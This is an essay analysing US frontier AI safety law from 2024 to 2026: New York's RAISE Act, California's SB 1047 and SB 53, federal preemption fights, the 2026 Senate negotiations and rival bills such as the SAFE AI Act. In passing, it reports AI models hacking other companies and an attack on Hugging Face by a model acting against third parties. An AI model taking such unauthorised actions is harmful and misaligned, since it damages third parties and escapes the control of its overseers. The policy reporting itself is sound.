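New York's amended law drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and largely follows California's. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to CIO Dive.

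Hochul said the law would hold the biggest developers accountable for their "safety and transparency protocols." She also said it built on California's law to create a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government "lags behind." This was a good answer to the complaint about fifty sets of state rules, because a second state had mostly copied the first. But she could make that argument only because she had cut parts of the bill to bring it closer to California's.

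Gov. Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order may have made signing more attractive to a Democratic governor.

### Whether better framing produced the laws

If better framing explains California's change, Wiener's new argument should have won over someone who would have rejected the same bill under the old one. The record can't show this, because almost everything else changed too:

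| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Prevent a catastrophe before it happens | Let the public see how companies manage the risk |
| Said to codify voluntary commitments | Yes | Yes |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
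| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the computing threshold | A state agency | The legislature |
| Final Senate vote | 29–9 or 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

The Senate votes fit the framing explanation least well. About as many senators voted for the new bill as for SB 1047, even though the new bill was far weaker and came with a new argument. Support in the Assembly rose by about ten votes, but SB 1047 had already passed there easily. Wiener did not need to win over the public either, since most voters who heard both sides had supported SB 1047. Newsom was the one who changed his decision, so any useful effect of the new framing must have been on him or on the people advising and lobbying him.

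Newsom's explanation for the veto does not fully account for his change of mind either. SB 53 still uses the size of a model's training run to decide which developers it covers, regardless of where the model is used, and puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue. SB 53 is also harder to adapt than SB 1047, which would have let an agency change the computing threshold each year. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The business groups made part of this criticism in 2025, citing the expert report's warning that rules based on company size could miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek.

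Newsom could reasonably reply that a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the penalty is small and the main duty is to publish information. Under SB 1047, a mistake might have kept a useful product off the market. That would be a good reason to sign SB 53, but it depends on what the bill required rather than how Wiener described it.

Wiener used some of the same language in 2024 and 2025, which makes the comparison slightly more useful. In 2024 he said SB 1047 was a light touch and merely codified companies' commitments, but Newsom vetoed it. Those claims were easier to believe about the 2025 bill because they were closer to the truth. Such language may persuade people only when it describes the bill accurately.

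The argument from federal inaction also grew stronger as events changed. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom cited safety guidance that a federal institute was preparing under President Biden. By July 2025, Trump was president, Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and the Senate had just rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, argued in Encode AI's announcement that California should act because the federal government had not. Both governors later made much the same argument. It might be persuasive, but supporters could not have pointed to these events in 2024, however they worded their case.

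The companies' circumstances had also changed. By SB 53's final votes, many of the same developers already had similar duties in the European Union, so California's extra demands were cheaper to meet than they would have been a year earlier. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives a blunter explanation in its headline.

Framing may still have mattered by influencing the bill's contents. Once Wiener and the expert group had made transparency the goal, a duty to publish a framework looked essential, while a ban on release looked out of place. Similarly, Greg Chaney's 2019 Idaho bill lost its bias requirement after he switched to arguing about secrecy. In such cases, it may be a mistake to ask whether the argument or the content won the votes, because the new argument helped the sponsor decide what to give up.

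New York offers a partial check on the effect of framing, because the bill's official purpose was already to require safety reports when it reached Hochul. She still made its sponsors agree to remove the ban on releasing dangerous models and to cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, the same proportion by which California's legislators had cut theirs.

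## Why broad public support has not produced a federal law

Congress has not passed a binding safety rule for frontier AI developers, although most voters say they want one. It came closest to agreement on AI on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill.

### The 99–1 vote

The House had passed the ten-year ban that May. Republican leaders attached it to the tax bill because the Senate can pass budget legislation with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. Special rules confine such bills to budget matters, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal money. PBS News reported that only states that backed off AI regulation would have received certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

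The ban's opponents had different reasons. Cantwell wanted to protect consumers. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to govern themselves. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Cruz offered Blackburn a five-year ban with exceptions for laws protecting both groups. She accepted, but about a day later she changed her mind and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

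These people could work together because they only had to reject one provision. To pass a safety law, they would also have had to agree on a regulator, a threshold and a penalty. The tally also exaggerates opposition to preemption. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the ban was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Tillis voted to keep it. The vote is good evidence that a ban with no federal standard to replace state laws could not pass the Senate, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted safety rules.

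### Preemption returns

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding California's rules with certainty still required an act of Congress.

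In 2026, supporters of preemption began to offer safety duties in exchange. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said when he introduced the FRONTIER Act in July that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation," and the sponsors promised in a summary to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

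Roll Call reported in September that preemption had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats, although House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries still cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

### The alarm of September 2026

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Several other current and former employees of the two companies publicly raised similar concerns. On September 12, Amodei said the industry must slow down, Altman agreed the same day, and Musk added his support, according to The Next Web's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

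Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had "never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation" before. President Trump found such requests suspicious. In the post where he called the danger a hoax, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy."

Legislators responded quickly. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that also planned to work on a federal framework, Solender reported. Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, which ARI published, the coalition cited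 "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents.

Much of this activity concerned existing bills, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. The warnings gave the bills' sponsors a new chance to ask for votes.

The most promising new effort was a Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating. Its prospects faded in less than three weeks:

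- September 10: senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- September 11: the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
- September 16: the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut," according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
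- September 29: the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Also on September 29, while AI executives were signing the White House accord, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. Warner requested unanimous consent, and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the failure doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Senators often make these requests expecting them to fail, because an objection puts an opponent on record.

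### What the main bills would do

The federal proposals rest on similar arguments but would give the government very different powers.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main argument | Main duties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing bill, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Evaluations led by industry are not enough | The Energy Department tests models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Oversight should keep pace with AI without hurting innovation | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
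| "Duty of care" draft, September 2026 | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Developers should prevent catastrophes | Developers take precautions, and the government can block some models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, by December 2026 | Trahan (D) | Voters want guardrails now | Independent evaluations, and the government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Self-regulation has already failed | Companies need approval to release advanced models |
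| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | No industry should police itself | Government testing, safety standards and liability, and the government can block models |

The duty of care draft was surprisingly strict for a bill backed by two senior Republicans. Companies would have had to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could have challenged a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan. The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. This was a dispute about how much the law would bind companies, because a duty of care means little until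 someone decides what evidence satisfies it. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

Cantwell released a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

By December 4, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test them.

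Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would cover models that companies use only internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." This power would let the government slow the technology down, whereas most legislators who complain about the speed of AI propose to help the government keep up.

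The bill's three sponsors defended it in different ways when they published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, wrote that models were hacking other companies while developers "write their own rules." Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote that companies should show they had "done their homework" before their systems were widely used, and praised the bill for letting Utah set its own safeguards. She did not mention the incidents or the warnings.

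Maloy makes a conservative case for a strict rule, appealing to personal responsibility and states' rights rather than fear of catastrophe. But there is no evidence yet that this argument persuades other Republicans, none of whom had joined the bill by early December.

In his announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promised "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development. Wiener had used the same adjective for SB 1047, which was also far stricter than the word suggests.

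### Sixty votes and the leaders' calendar

In 2026 Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so a safety bill backed by every Democrat would still have needed 13 Republican votes to reach 60 and overcome a filibuster. Sponsors therefore had to look for partners in the other party, but the 60-vote threshold did not directly defeat any of the bills above, because none of them reached a floor vote.

Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but Republicans who signed one would have been openly defying their leaders.

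In the Senate, a leader's support was not enough without agreement among the negotiators. Thune, who controls the Senate's schedule, was helping to write a bill. On September 15, he called it the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction." Senator John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, saw no solution ready for a vote and cited the short time available and other priorities. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

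Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, attributed the delay to other unfinished business, including a budget and election security, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner instead said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." Solender's examples support Warner, since Congress passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the January 6 attack and the COVID pandemic. The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming, but they had not disrupted most people's lives as the pandemic did.

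### What Trump opposed

*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026) reports that Trump led the opposition to new AI rules in September, while Vice President JD Vance urged caution and Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. In the Senate that would be 67 votes, or all 47 Democrats and 20 Republicans.

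Trump's language then softened. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

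These statements suggest that Trump had come to accept that AI needs some control, but not that Congress should require it. The administration was already controlling some models, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalize this practice. Trump's disagreement with Schiff is therefore partly about who holds the power. A statute would limit the president's discretion to restrict models informally and bind the next president too.

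Trump's opposition may also have weakened the case for urgency. A Republican who worries about dangerous models but trusts the administration can cite the task force and the accord as reasons to wait. Democrats who distrust Trump have a different problem, because most of their bills would give new powers to his commerce secretary.

### The price of preemption

Disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws makes it harder to reach 60 votes, even when most senators would accept some kind of safety rule. Suppose a testing bill without preemption has the support of 45 Democrats and 8 Republicans, or 53 votes. Adding preemption gains 15 Republicans but loses 12 Democrats, for a total of 56. Neither version passes, although 68 senators would vote for at least one of them.

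The history of the FRONTIER Act fits this pattern. By December, Obernolte, its original Republican sponsor, had not formally joined the version that leaves stronger state laws in place, though Trahan said they were still talking. Preemption may not be the only reason, since the revision also gave the government power to block models, which Obernolte might have disliked anyway.

The three leading bills omit preemption, a change from 2025 that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." But most of the sponsors are Democrats, who had less reason to offer concessions after the midterms because their party was about to take control of Congress. Preemption could return if one of the bills needs Republican votes to pass. The SAFE AI Act is more interesting because Maloy treats the freedom of states as a reason to support a federal rule, the same principle that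 Blackburn and the Republican governors used against the ban in 2025.

### Industry money and industry bills

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the law. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. That November, the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan.

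An early advertisement against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company with immigration enforcement contracts, rather than the RAISE Act. This made sense in a Democratic primary, and it suggests that the super PAC did not expect voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI. A company or investor can use this strategy to hurt a safety bill's sponsor politically without persuading anyone that the bill is bad. The effect of the spending is hard to measure because the primary was crowded and the attacks brought Bores national publicity as an advocate of AI safety.

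Industry money went to both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. But a company that funds such candidates may still want a mild law. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later.

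There is no direct evidence that campaign spending stopped a federal safety bill. No such bill reached the floor, so researchers cannot compare the votes of members who received industry money with the votes of those who did not. Spending could still have discouraged members from sponsoring a bill or leaders from scheduling one. Anthropic's draft is better evidence of an attempt to shape the law itself, but it doesn't show that legislators adopted any of the company's wording.

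### Why voters put little pressure on Congress

Legislators might overcome some of these obstacles if they expected to lose their seats for doing nothing, but in mid-2026 they had little reason to expect this. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

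A quarter of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. About 2 percent of voters thought extinction likely and did rank AI in their top two, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 percent ranked it that high. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people only slightly more likely to treat it as a priority.

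The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because the question allowed only two issues. Someone who ranked AI third, behind prices and health care, would look the same in the results as someone who never thought about it. Voters may also care but doubt that any politician can prevent extinction. Still, a representative with limited time has good reason to look at voters' first two issues.

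Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered another explanation, arguing that a danger remains theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter as much to voters. This explanation is plausible, but the poll did not test it, and software and manufacturing differ from other industries in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

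The poll also came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have become more important to voters by the November midterms. The September polls mostly measured how worried people were and which policies they preferred, which doesn't show how many would base their vote on AI. Transformer's December poll found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, but this also doesn't show how they rank AI against other issues. A pollster would have to repeat The Argument's question, with the same choice of two issues, to measure any change.

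Politicians began to act as though AI was becoming more important to voters. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat running for reelection, called for sweeping federal action in September. Former President Barack Obama urged potential presidential candidates to develop a "very clear plan" for AI. By December, Moran was arguing that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should address voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, while Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. These politicians may have been responding to a change among voters or preparing for one.

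### What the September alarm achieved

The alarm brought more attention to AI safety, gave existing bills new momentum, and probably contributed to stronger proposals. In June, the main House draft combined modest duties with preemption of state laws. Six months later, the three leading bills would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Beyer cited both the incidents and the experts' warnings as reasons for urgency. The summer's break-ins were already pushing legislators in the same direction, so it is impossible to say how much Coxon and the other employees contributed.

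The alarm's effect on bipartisanship was less clear. In September, members of both parties founded a caucus, wrote joint letters and promoted joint bills. But by December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three leading proposals with a Republican sponsor. The stricter proposals had attracted less Republican support than the milder FRONTIER Act of July, which suggests that members of both parties found it easier to agree that AI was dangerous than to agree on how to respond.

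The midterms will remove one obstacle, because Democrats will take control in January and their leaders, including Lieu, will decide which bills come to a vote. They will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump could still veto them. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.
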